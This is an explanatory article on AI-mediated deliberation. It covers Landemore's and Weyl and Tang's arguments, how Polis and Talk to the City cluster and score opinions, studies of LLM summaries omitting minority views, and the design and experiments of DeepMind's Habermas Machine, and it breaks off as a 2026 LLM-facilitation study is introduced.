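# AI-mediated deliberation: the Habermas Machine, Polis and the Plurality movement

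## What AI is supposed to scale, and the case made in Plurality

AI-mediated deliberation is the use of artificial intelligence to help a group discuss a public question and work out what they can agree on. Deliberation here means discussion in which people give reasons, hear others' reasons and may change their minds before making a collective decision. Juries and committees have long worked this way. Since the 2010s, a loose group of programmers, officials and researchers has tried to extend deliberation to thousands or millions of people. They first used websites and statistics, and more recently large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to read, summarise and write.

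A few organisations built most of the tools. The Computational Democracy Project, a US non-profit, maintains Polis, a website where participants vote on one another's short statements. The AI Objectives Institute, also a non-profit, makes Talk to the City, which uses an LLM to help people explore large bodies of opinion. A team at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an LLM system that drafts a statement for a group to endorse. The Collective Intelligence Project, a policy organisation, runs Alignment Assemblies, which TIME describes as online forums where ordinary citizens give their views on topics such as the uses and ethics of AI.

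### Why deliberation stays small

Deliberation is hard to scale largely because it takes time. If 150 people each speak for five minutes, one round takes twelve and a half hours. With a million people, it takes nine and a half years without a break. In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale University, puts the limit for real deliberation somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people. Above that, societies leave the discussion to a few people, usually elected representatives. Landemore considers this a loss of legitimacy. According to the theory of deliberative democracy, people are obliged to obey a law only if it results from public reasoning among equals, and most of the people who must obey took no part in that reasoning.

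Mini-publics, small groups of citizens that deliberate on a public question, are a partial remedy. Organisers usually draw the members by lot so that the group mirrors the population. The best-known kind is the citizens' assembly, such as France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose 150 members produced 149 proposals in nine months.

The American political scientist James Fishkin argues that mass participation, political equality and real deliberation are hard to achieve all at once. This is Fishkin's trilemma. In a national referendum, for example, everyone may vote and every vote counts the same, but no voter has to hear an argument. An open online forum lets anyone join and argue, but the people with the most free time, or an organised lobby, end up writing most of what the others read. A citizens' assembly gives its members an equal hearing and time to think, but it leaves out everyone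 else, which in France meant about 67 million people.

People disagree about what counts as real deliberation, but most participants in the dispute use the standard set by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. For Habermas, people reach agreement through reasons when each accepts the conclusion because the arguments for it seem good, not because of threats, money or rank. Everyone must have an equal chance to raise topics and criticise proposals, so that the only pressure left is what he calls the "unforced force of the better argument". Discussion aims at this kind of agreement, though in practice a majority vote has to end it. Everyone's willingness to sign a text is therefore not enough for agreement in Habermas's sense, which also depends on how they came to sign it.

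Habermas expected only parliaments, courts and public agencies to meet this standard. The wider public would supply those bodies with topics through unregulated discussion. Landemore objects that unregulated discussion reproduces existing inequalities of power and silences some people, so there is little reason to trust the agenda it produces. She wants something between the two, in which large numbers of ordinary people set the agenda through structured discussion.

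### Landemore's case for AI, and what she gives up

France tried something close to this in 2019, with very little technology. President Emmanuel Macron answered the Yellow Vest protests with a two-month Great National Debate. By Landemore's count, it included about 10,000 town-hall meetings with some 500,000 participants, 21 assemblies of randomly selected citizens, and 1.9 million contributions to a government website. She estimates that about 1.5% of the population, roughly a million people, took part directly. Retired people, men and Macron's sympathisers were over-represented at the local meetings, and the lower-income residents of the urban fringe who had started the protests were largely missing. Contributors to the website could not reply to one another. At the end, nobody had a sound way to combine what came out of the self-selected meetings, random assemblies, grievance books and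 web posts.

Landemore considers two ways AI might improve on this. One is Mass Online Deliberation, a design by Cyril Velikanov, a retired Russian engineer. Everyone enters a single virtual room, an algorithm groups similar proposals and comments so that each person can survey the whole, and randomly drawn participants moderate and evaluate. Landemore would give the moderating, grouping, editing and translating to AI and leave people only the judging. She still has doubts about the design, because nobody in such a room reads everything and most people might scroll passively. Volunteers may also be quite unlike the population, and shy or vulnerable participants may go along with whatever consensus seems to be forming.

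She finds more promise in many randomly selected assemblies, rotating over time, with AI helping to run them and expose their members to the full range of views. Random selection gives a statistical reason to expect that an assembly will conclude roughly what the public would if it had the same chance to deliberate. She cites Ireland, where about two thirds of voters supported legal abortion in the 2018 referendum, close to the proportion in the citizens' assembly that had considered the question earlier.

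Landemore acknowledges that both designs fall short of the original ideal. She asks deliberative democrats to "let go of the ideal of all minds engaged in one common deliberation" and to accept an approximation. People in Velikanov's room share a space but see only what the algorithm selects, while people in the rotating assemblies exchange reasons only with members of their own assembly. In the published version of her argument, *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, she therefore answers the title question with "a qualified yes".

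She rules out having a model compose a policy from people's written opinions as a substitute for deliberation. She mentions that DeepMind researchers were exploring such a model in 2022. She thinks it would give a far better picture of public opinion than a poll and might be a good starting point for deliberation, but the people who gave their opinions would not have exchanged any reasons.

Others doubt the whole undertaking. Equality by Lot's *AI-enabled deliberative democracy* (2022), a post on a blog about choosing officials by lot, points out that enthusiasts have promised mass participation with each new medium since radio, and that AI differs mainly in being "essentially magic". The history is a fair warning, but the post criticizes the promise that millions will all be heard and all contribute equally, which Landemore does not make. Unlike radio and video calls, AI can also condense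 what a million people have written into a length that one person can read. Particular tools have to be tested to settle whether the condensed version is faithful and whether reading it amounts to hearing the people behind it.

### The argument of Plurality

The movement's fullest statement of its aims is *Plurality* (2024), a public-domain book by E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. They wrote it with volunteers who worked openly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Weyl and Tang are less concerned than Landemore with the theory of legitimacy. They focus on "technology for collaboration across social difference", meaning tools that let people who differ in party, religion, trade or language do things together while remaining different. In *Why I Am a Pluralist* (2022), Weyl had already adopted the name "Plurality" for the direction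 he wanted technology to take.

In passages that Kramer selected from the book for *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy*, Weyl and Tang start from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between social collapse and authoritarian rule. Weyl and Tang think technology is narrowing the corridor from both sides. Social media and cryptography weaken shared norms and put some activities beyond the reach of law, while machine learning makes surveillance easier and lets small groups of engineers set rules for billions of people. They add that democratic governments used to build technology, such as the early internet, but now mostly try to restrain it.

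Weyl and Tang reject two visions of the future. In what they call Technocracy, AI and a small elite run the economy and distribute the proceeds, while everyone else has little political say. They object that a single planning system covers up or erases the differences between people. Under Libertarianism, people organize society mainly through property rights and free contracts, and anyone who dislikes an arrangement leaves it. Weyl and Tang object that its advocates treat democracy as a breakdown, a fallback for badly matched communities. They also oppose keeping democracy as it is, since they expect it to stagnate and lose ground to both rivals.

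In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang treat difference as a resource, even though it often leads to conflict. They argue, with examples from mathematics, physics and biology, that no single model explains a complex world, so a society needs people who see it differently. They also draw on the sociologist Georg Simmel, who held that modern individuals are distinct because each belongs to a different combination of groups, such as those at work, at worship and in politics. Two people who disagree on one question are therefore often on the same side of another, and tools can look for those connections. The book's practical example is g0v, a Taiwanese community of civic programmers who built rival versions of government websites. Some of these became more popular than the originals, and ministries adopted the improvements on the official sites.

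For discussion, *Plurality* favours Polis and Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that attaches a correction to a post when users who normally disagree both rate it helpful. It proposes extending such systems with LLMs so that participants could reply in their own words instead of only voting up or down. To verify identity, it would rely on people and institutions that already know a person, such as friends, schools and doctors, instead of one central database. It also proposes local currencies, shared forms of ownership and virtual reality.

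For voting, *Plurality* builds on Weyl's earlier work on quadratic voting, in which each voter receives a budget of credits and *n* votes on one issue cost *n*² credits. With 100 credits, a voter can cast ten votes on a single issue (10² = 100) or five votes on each of four issues (4 × 5² = 100). Voters can thus show how strongly they feel about an issue, but each additional vote on it costs more, from one credit for the first to nineteen for the tenth.

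*Plurality* adds a correction for correlated votes. If 10,000 people vote independently, as if by tossing coins, most of their votes cancel out, and the typical margin is around 100, the square root of 10,000. A bloc that casts 10,000 identical votes moves the result by 10,000. Weyl and Tang conclude that a bloc of *N* fully correlated votes should count as only √*N*, so this one would count as 100. When people who usually disagree vote the same way, their votes would then count for more than the same number of votes from people who always agree.

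### Reviews of the case

The most detailed review is *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024) by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin had endorsed the book and supplied one of its examples, and he, Weyl and the economist Zoë Hitzig had earlier invented a funding method based on the same quadratic idea. He accepts the book's broad aim and recommends trials in social media, blockchain projects and local government. He also shares its interest in conversation, and he estimates that the success of governance depends about 20% on the formal voting rule and 80% on how people communicate before they vote.

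Given that sympathy, his doubts carry some weight. The square-root correction requires somebody to determine who is independent of whom, and organised groups have posed as unconnected individuals for centuries. If a system measured independence from social media posts, people would write posts to look independent. Buterin proposes measuring it from the votes themselves. Each pair of voters shares one vote, which the system divides among the issues on which the two agree. In his example, YES leads NO by three voters to two. The three YES voters agree on almost everything, so each pair's vote is split across several issues, and together their pairs put only 11/12 of a vote behind YES. The two NO voters agree on nothing else, so their pair puts a whole vote behind NO, and NO wins. Anyone who values political equality in Fishkin's sense will object, because a majority has lost for agreeing too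 often. Buterin also concedes that his method is not ideal against a person who controls many accounts; finding the best rule is still an open research problem.

Buterin also notes that "healthy connections between people matter" and "voting rules should discount correlated votes" are separate claims, and a reader may accept one and reject the other. He finds almost nothing in the book about some ideas being better than others, only about drawing on more of them. The philosophy can also support opposite conclusions. It could justify welcoming billionaires because they add diversity to a world of similar nation-states, or welcoming active states because they add diversity to a world of similar billionaires. He therefore treats Plurality as a set of ideas to consider alongside other views. If he is right, evidence that one tool works does little to support the rest of the programme.

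Weyl had a more hostile exchange before the book appeared, over an essay in which he attacked technocracy. He argued that experts have their own insular culture and biases, so supposedly objective policies need correction from the knowledge of ordinary people. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, replied that Weyl had invented his opponents, since the people he named were well aware of the limits of models. Alexander also complained that critics of planning always cite the same three failures. After Weyl answered, Alexander withdrew part of the charge in a follow-up on the same blog, admitting that Weyl had used other examples as well.

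The complaint that *Plurality* argues against invented opponents is still partly justified. In Buterin's summary, the book's "Technocracy" includes the Chinese Communist Party, the World Economic Forum and American advocates of a universal basic income, who have little in common. Many people would defend a much more ordinary arrangement, in which expert agencies answer to elected governments. Weyl and Tang's only argument against this view is that existing democracy is stagnating, and that claim needs evidence more than any other part of their case.

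Weyl had already partly accepted one of the sceptics' points. Farrell and Weyl (2021), in *Can Big Tech Serve Democracy?*, a review of two books on technology and government, agreed that new tools might help but argued that politics come first. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, says more bluntly that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-augmented deliberation in ways that serve democracy.

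### What Tang argues now

Tang left the ministry in 2024 and is now Taiwan's cyber ambassador-at-large. Much of Tang's recent work concerns how the public should make decisions about AI itself. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) called for randomly selected citizens to help govern it. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, now wants a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to decide how fast the most powerful systems advance. By contrast, in an interview in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets, and argued that translation and other uses known to be safe should keep accelerating, using computing power meant for systems that nobody understands. Tang also said that outsiders must be able to verify what any AI system is doing. Frazier (2026),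 in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, interviewed Tang about such assemblies in October and noted that polls give only a broad indication of which AI rules the public would accept.

In November, Tang (2026) proposed in *AI Referees Can Help* that publicly accountable AI "referees" could move online arguments away from whose side a person is on and towards what is actually happening. A week later, in *AI to Amplify Civic Participation*, Tang (2026) described phoning New York City's 311 helpline about an identity card. The staff were courteous, but the system had no category for the question and no route to the official who knew the answer. Tang concluded that AI in government should connect residents with the workers who can solve their problems and should not replace those workers.

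A trial in Taipei the same month went further. At a Taiwan Foundation for Democracy forum that Tang joined online, an AI agent replaced the human who normally chairs a discussion table. 王 (2026), in *台灣民主基金會舉辦「AI審議」論壇 嘗試以人工智慧代理人擔任桌長*, reported that the agent led a group of citizens in discussing phones in schools and had to chair fairly while sorting points of agreement from dispute as they arose. Chairing a table is skilled human work, so Tang's New York principle does not obviously permit handing it to a machine. A defender could answer that there will never be enough trained chairs for a million people.

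Tang's New York article also praises Polis for having "no dunk button and no reply thread". Participants can agree, disagree or pass, and in Tang's view this design rewards people for finding words that others can live with. It also prevents them from answering an argument, which on Habermas's account is most of deliberation. In Tang's account of Taiwan's ride-sharing debate, stakeholders later took up the most widely supported proposals in face-to-face discussion and while writing regulations, so the group that exchanged reasons was much smaller than the group that had voted.

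## How Polis and Talk to the City turn many opinions into a map

A Polis consultation begins with an open question, such as what should change in a town, and usually a few statements that the organisers write. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements, up to 140 characters long, for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone else's. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus* (Journal of Linguistic Anthropology), traces two reasons that Colin Megill, one of the founders, has given for leaving out replies. The first is that a few people write nearly everything on most social media, while almost anyone will click a button. The second is that without replies, every response is one person's vote on one statement, which a computer can easily analyse.

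### From votes to opinion groups

The developers explain their method in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021). The votes go into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, with agree counted as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Few people vote on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average of the votes cast on that statement. If 60% agreed and 40% disagreed, for example, everyone who didn't vote on it gets 0.2. The software leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes, since people with so many filled-in answers would bunch up in the middle of the map. The developers call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

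With 100 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 100 dimensions, too many to draw. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces these to two. It finds the direction along which participants differ most, which is in effect a weighted combination of statements. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for as much of the remaining difference as possible. These two directions become the axes of the map, and people who voted alike appear close together. Statements that everyone supports hardly affect the map, because they do not separate anyone. The map also leaves out much of the variation in the votes. In Taiwan's consultation on Uber, the two axes together captured about 28% of it.

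People with few votes still land too near the centre, so the software multiplies their distance from it by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ the number the person voted on. For someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements, the distance doubles (√4 = 2).

K-means clustering then divides the map into opinion groups. The algorithm starts with a fixed number of centre points and assigns each participant to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average position of its participants and repeats both steps until the groups settle. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer participants are to their own group than to the others. A new number has to come out best four times in a row before the display changes. Since the minimum is two, Polis will show separate groups even if opinion is one continuous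 spread. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* says that there is no one "right way" to find groups, and that Polis uses k-means because its results are fairly predictable and easy to interpret.

### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis ranks statements by group-informed consensus. For each group, it estimates the probability that a member agrees with the statement:

(1 + agree votes) / (2 + votes cast)

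The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half before anyone votes. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together. Suppose there are two groups, of 80 and 20 people, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 76 agree: 77/82 ≈ 0.94 | 4 agree: 5/22 ≈ 0.23 | 80% | 0.21 |
| Statement 2 | 56 agree: 57/82 ≈ 0.70 | 14 agree: 15/22 ≈ 0.68 | 70% | 0.47 |

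Statement 2 wins although ten fewer people support it, because the score rewards support in every group and the size of a group hardly matters. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, this is deliberate because it lets even one small group, if united in opposition, keep a statement from scoring high, which protects minorities from the "tyranny of the majority". It also lets an organised bloc do this to any statement it dislikes, if the bloc is large enough to form its own group.

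The developers acknowledge that the score can vary a lot with the groups the clustering produces. The number of groups also matters, since a statement with 70% support in every group scores about 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five. Comparing scores from different consultations therefore makes little sense.

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) found in *The Structure of Bridging* that Polis can rank a statement that most of the larger group rejects above one that has a majority in both groups. In their example, 100 people are split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of them support a statement. Leaving aside the extra 1 and 2, the statement scores 0.36 if 60% of each group supports it (0.6 × 0.6), but 0.43 if all 30 members of the smaller group and only 30 of the 70 in the larger group support it.

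More broadly, they object that Polis relies on a single division into groups, which may miss other important disagreements. They would instead look at every pair of people who support a statement, measure how often the two vote differently on all other statements, and add up the results. A statement then scores well if its supporters usually disagree with each other. In their tests, these rankings held up much better than Polis's when votes were missing.

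### Whether the result is a consensus

Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city, tried Polis once and gave it up, partly because of concerns about data protection. He told Connor that the statements Polis presented as consensus had "no substantive connections" with one another. This was only one trial, and Connor found no other public complaint like it. But arithmetic supports his complaint, because a list of popular statements is not necessarily a position that many people hold. If three statements each have 70% support, as few as 10% of participants may support all three.

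Connor argues that the developers treat consensus as a pattern already present in the votes, which software only has to reveal. For Habermas, people have to produce consensus through discussion. Nobody at the Computational Democracy Project answered her messages, but the project's own guidance partly addresses her criticism. Small and colleagues describe the map as something "to be fed to subsequent processes". The project's methods guide, outlined in its *Introduction*, includes a warning about "the danger of engineering false consensus". Barry, in *Integrating Polis with Citizens Assemblies*, sets out six strategies for combining the tool with face-to-face deliberation, so that Polis helps to find the topics and an assembly discusses them. Connor's criticism still applies whenever an official takes the list of high-scoring statements as the public's conclusion without further discussion.

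Critics also worry that the most popular statements will be too bland to act on, but residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, backed specific demands when they used Polis in 2018. They voted 606 to 25 for more choice of internet providers, and 509 to 23 for officials to abstain from voting on projects in which they had connections. The second demand would be unwelcome to some of the people in charge.

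Text written by an LLM did much worse. In 2023 the developers had Claude, Anthropic's LLM, sort the Bowling Green statements into topics, summarise them and write new statements that were likely to win agreement. They hoped to reduce the work of running large consultations. They held that participants must know if a consultation includes text from an LLM, but the LLM's statements would look just like the ones that people wrote. One of Claude's drafts read, in part, "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". Connor points out that the residents' complaints about property developers, cable prices and conflicts of interest were missing. Claude had worked from its own summary, which already omitted the names of streets and companies. Nobody showed the drafts to residents, so it is unknown whether residents would have agreed with them.

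Polis itself still does not use LLMs, according to Connor. Its algorithms run only on the votes, so it works in any language. Experiments like this one do use LLMs, as do separate tools that analyse the data Polis collects.

People also choose for themselves whether to take part in Polis. The score partly corrects for this because it depends on the rate of agreement within each group, so one side gains little by turning out in larger numbers. But people who never hear of a consultation are missing from the map, and the clustering may merge a small minority into a larger group. The developers' answer is better outreach. For the Uber consultation, organisers invited both taxi and Uber drivers and bought Facebook advertisements to reach people of different genders and from different regions.

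Moderators also have a lot of influence. In the same consultation, they removed about half of the nearly 200 statements, which they considered unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Small and colleagues accept that moderation can introduce bias and that Polis depends on "benevolent moderators".

The order in which statements appear also affects the result. Polis gives each statement a priority by multiplying four numbers and squaring the product:

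- the estimated share of votes that are agree votes
- the share of votes that are not passes
- a number that is higher for statements that help to place people on the map
- a number for newness, which starts at nine and falls towards one as votes come in

Other things being equal, a statement with 80% agreement is 16 times as likely to come up next as one with 20%, because (0.8/0.2)² = 16. Popular statements therefore collect more votes. Early statements also collect more, because people who vote on the first day don't see later ones unless they come back. The developers call the ordering rule "somewhat ad hoc and heuristic" and have suggested emailing participants when new statements arrive.

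### Talk to the City and the Recursive Public pilot

Talk to the City works from free text, such as survey answers or written submissions, and does not need votes. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. An LLM first extracts the main claims from the text and rewrites them in a uniform style, which reduces the need to remove duplicates by hand. The software then converts each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for claims with similar meanings. Clustering algorithms group the claims by their embeddings, and an LLM writes a label and a summary for each group. The result is a map on which similar claims are close together.

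Polis groups people, while Talk to the City groups ideas. Talk to the City can show as many topics as the organisers want, including ideas that many people share but nobody puts first. But because it has no votes, its map cannot show how many people would accept someone else's claim.

Devine and colleagues used both tools in the Recursive Public pilot, one of ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023 to test public input into AI. The AI Objectives Institute ran it with the British think tank Chatham House and vTaiwan, a civic technology community. The team reports engaging about 1,000 people, more than 700 of whom took part in the online consultations. The participants were far from representative of the public. In the international group, 52% came from the United Kingdom, about 65% were men and half worked in or around AI. The team defended this by saying it wanted to include all the relevant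 voices rather than a representative sample.

Participants first used Polis to say what the priorities for governing AI should be. The question was too broad for the votes to divide people into distinct groups, so the team mapped the statements with Talk to the City. They kept the 250 of 389 statements that had more than five votes and on which over 75% of voters had voted the same way. The map had nine topics. People mostly agreed about digital rights, concentrated power over AI and AI's environmental costs, and were more divided about geopolitics and international governance. The 75% rule excluded the most contested statements from the map.

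For two topics, Talk to the City proposed labels that were hard to tell apart: "AI and Environmental Sustainability" and "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation". An analyst read the statements, renamed the topics "Conservationism" and "Techno-environmentalism", and wrote the descriptions of all nine topics by hand. The team cautions that other analysts could reasonably have described them differently.

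Participants agreed much less often on a narrower question, whether AI should adapt its answers on matters such as women's rights to local laws and culture. On the broad question, 307 of the 389 statements had at least 70% agreement. On the narrow one, only 2 of 51 statements reached that level in an international group of young people, but 43 of 75 did in Taiwan, so the narrowness of the question can't fully explain the lower agreement.

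The team also had Claude summarise the young people's discussion and reported "strong alignment" with the summaries that people had written. Claude's table of results should have raised doubts. It sorted the statements into three themes and gave 203 disagree votes for all three together, but a single statement, that ChatGPT should answer questions on women's rights differently in different countries, had drawn 207. Claude's figures were therefore not vote totals, yet the team published them beside the correct counts for individual statements.

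### How well summaries keep minority views

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects such tools to group thousands of contributions by theme while preserving minority positions that would otherwise be lost. Researchers have begun to measure whether LLM summaries do this.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests 18 LLMs on opinions from people in the United States. The researchers had 4,500 people write an opinion and rate a summary, and used the ratings to train a model that predicts how well a summary represents a given opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Summaries scored lower for those who said yes, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers used software to pick out unusual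 opinions instead, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen opinions showed almost no gap, so the difference did not come just from comparing a small group with a large one.

The bias was consistent but modest. The scores are predictions that correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), though better than those of any LLM the researchers tried as a judge. The summaries came from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and newer models may do better. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which supports using AI in deliberation, cites the finding as a reason for more research. It also repeats a claim that the order of the opinions affects the summary, but the 2025 researchers tested this and found no meaningful evidence for it.

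Canada asked the public about its national AI strategy in 2025 and received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. The government used LLMs to classify the responses, had staff review the work at several stages, and drew on the output when writing its report. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared the responses on education and trust with the six sentences that the report devoted to each topic. It used embeddings to measure how close each response was to the nearest sentence, and counted participants as excluded if their closeness was more than one standard deviation below the average. By this measure, 16.9% of participants were excluded on education and 15.3% on trust.

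Those two percentages mean little, because in any bell-shaped distribution about 16% of cases fall that far below the average. The differences between groups are more informative. Mahajan counted as excluded 88% of the 193 participants who distrusted technology and its oversight, 79% of the 173 critics of educational technology, and none of the 335 who wrote about skills for the workforce.

Mahajan's data only partly support his conclusion that AI summaries favour views close to official policy. The summary covered almost everyone in a group that was sceptical of AI in education, but missed half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation. One of the six sentences on trust also mentioned strong scepticism. Mahajan accepts that a low score is a reason to investigate, not proof of exclusion, since a summary may restate an angry comment fairly in more general words. He also had no summary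 written entirely by people for comparison, so the omissions may be due to the LLMs, the staff or the decision to give each topic six sentences.

A six-sentence summary has to leave out most of what thousands of people wrote, whoever writes it. In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026), Beth Simone Noveck argues that every act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears. She proposes five standards for governments that use AI to listen: they should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, let readers trace a summary back to the evidence, let the people it represents contest it, and connect it to decisions that matter.

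Polis does better on the first and third of these because people vote on statements in the participants' own words. Claude's table in the Recursive Public pilot fails the third because nobody could trace its totals back to votes. For the fourth, Mahajan has built an open-source tool with pages where participants can check whether a summary covered their submission. The tool needs the original responses. Canada had published them, which also made his audit possible.

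## How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement, and whether that is deliberation

Polis and Talk to the City show where people agree, but neither produces a text that a group could adopt as its own. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts such a text, called a group statement, from people's opinions on a question. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

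A round takes about 15 minutes. About five people each spend five minutes writing a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system returns several group statements, which the participants rank. Each person then criticises the winning statement in writing, again in private. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the group ranks those too. Finally, everyone chooses between the first winner and the top-ranked revised statement.

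The participants never communicate with one another. Mediators call this caucus mediation. Each person talks privately with the mediator, who looks for a proposal everyone can accept.

### Drafting, predicting and voting

Before participants see any statement, the system chooses among its own drafts in an election based on predicted votes. The first of its two models writes 16 candidate statements. This model is a version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind LLM with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on statements that earlier participants had rated highly.

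The second is a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. It predicts how much each person would agree with each draft, given what that person wrote. The researchers trained it on real rankings using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options. If a person's scores for statements A and B are *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ, the probability of preferring A is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))

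Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The system uses the scores to predict how each person would rank the 16 drafts, then runs a simulated election in which a voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. It repeats this procedure to produce several statements. The participants then rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule combines their rankings. In a 2026 follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues attribute most of the system's success in winning endorsement to the simulated election.

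The Schulze method compares statements two at a time. If one statement beats every other, it wins. Sometimes none does, because the majorities form a cycle. Suppose that in a group of nine, A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The method then compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the number of winning votes in its narrowest victory. A reaches C through B with a strength of 6, while C reaches A with a strength of only 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, by 7 to 5, and wins. Tessler and colleagues chose the method because it prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

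The rule can favour a compromise, but it doesn't always. Suppose five people rank two opposing statements, A and B, and a compromise, C. If two people rank them A > C > B, two rank them B > C > A, and one ranks them C > A > B, then C beats each rival by 3 to 2. But if three people rank them A > C > B and two rank them B > C > A, then A beats each rival by 3 to 2, even though two people put A last and nobody put C last.

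Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, call the method "inherently majoritarian". They would add a condition called the proportional veto core, which lets a coalition block a statement if all its members prefer enough of the alternatives to it. Smaller coalitions need more alternatives, so a coalition of 40% must prefer more than 60% of them. In the second example, the two dissenters are 40% of the group and both prefer B and C, two thirds of the statements, to A, so they can block A. The other three can block B in the same way, which leaves C. In tests on simulated people, Chooi and colleagues found that the Schulze method can choose statements that fall well short of this condition.

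So the voting rule alone does not protect a minority. How minorities fare depends on what the drafts contain and how much the critiques change them.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each group to mediate. Mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer (about 126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators'. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the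 minority's view.

The machine's advantage over amateurs was modest and applied only to first drafts, since these groups had no critique round. A human writer might have made good use of the group's objections. In the main experiments, participants preferred the machine's revised statement to its first one 64% to 68% of the time. Fifty more groups ranked statements from a version that received their critiques above statements from a version that did not, so people were not simply favouring a text because they had worked on it.

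Participants also said, before and after, how far they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the share on one side and the share on the other, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, the equivalent of one person changing sides in one group out of five. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. However, participants said their view had come closer to the group's in only 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%.

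In 75 other groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement, and agreement did not change. Tessler and colleagues describe these people as having exchanged views directly, but like those who used the machine, they could not answer one another, so the experiments never compare the machine with an ordinary discussion. AI may not be essential to the effect. Groups converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, and Tessler and colleagues suggest that caucus mediation itself may be responsible.

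To measure how much minority views counted, the researchers turned each text into an embedding and placed it on a line between a plain yes and a plain no to the question. They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in determining where the group statement fell on that line. Minorities made up 29% of members on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. The critique round thus gave minorities some of the protection that the voting rule lacks. But these weights are averages, and they measure which way a text leans, not whether it contains the minority's reasons. People's own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, with majorities growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and minorities in 20% to 26%.

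Most of these participants came from a crowdsourcing website. For a more representative test, the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who mirrored the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Agreement rose as before. There was also some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

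This virtual assembly had no expert testimony, which citizens' assemblies normally include, so it is hard to say whether the shifts reflect better-informed judgement. The researchers also checked whether the machine had influenced people's opinions, and found no significant link between the side its statements favoured and the way opinions moved. Their test would not detect subtler influence, such as giving one argument more prominence than another.

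### Later experiments with other LLMs

Another Google DeepMind team did find some influence in a different setting. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people help divide $7,200 among nine charities. They worked in groups of three and, unlike users of the Habermas Machine, talked to one another in five-minute text chats. An LLM facilitated the chat in most rounds.

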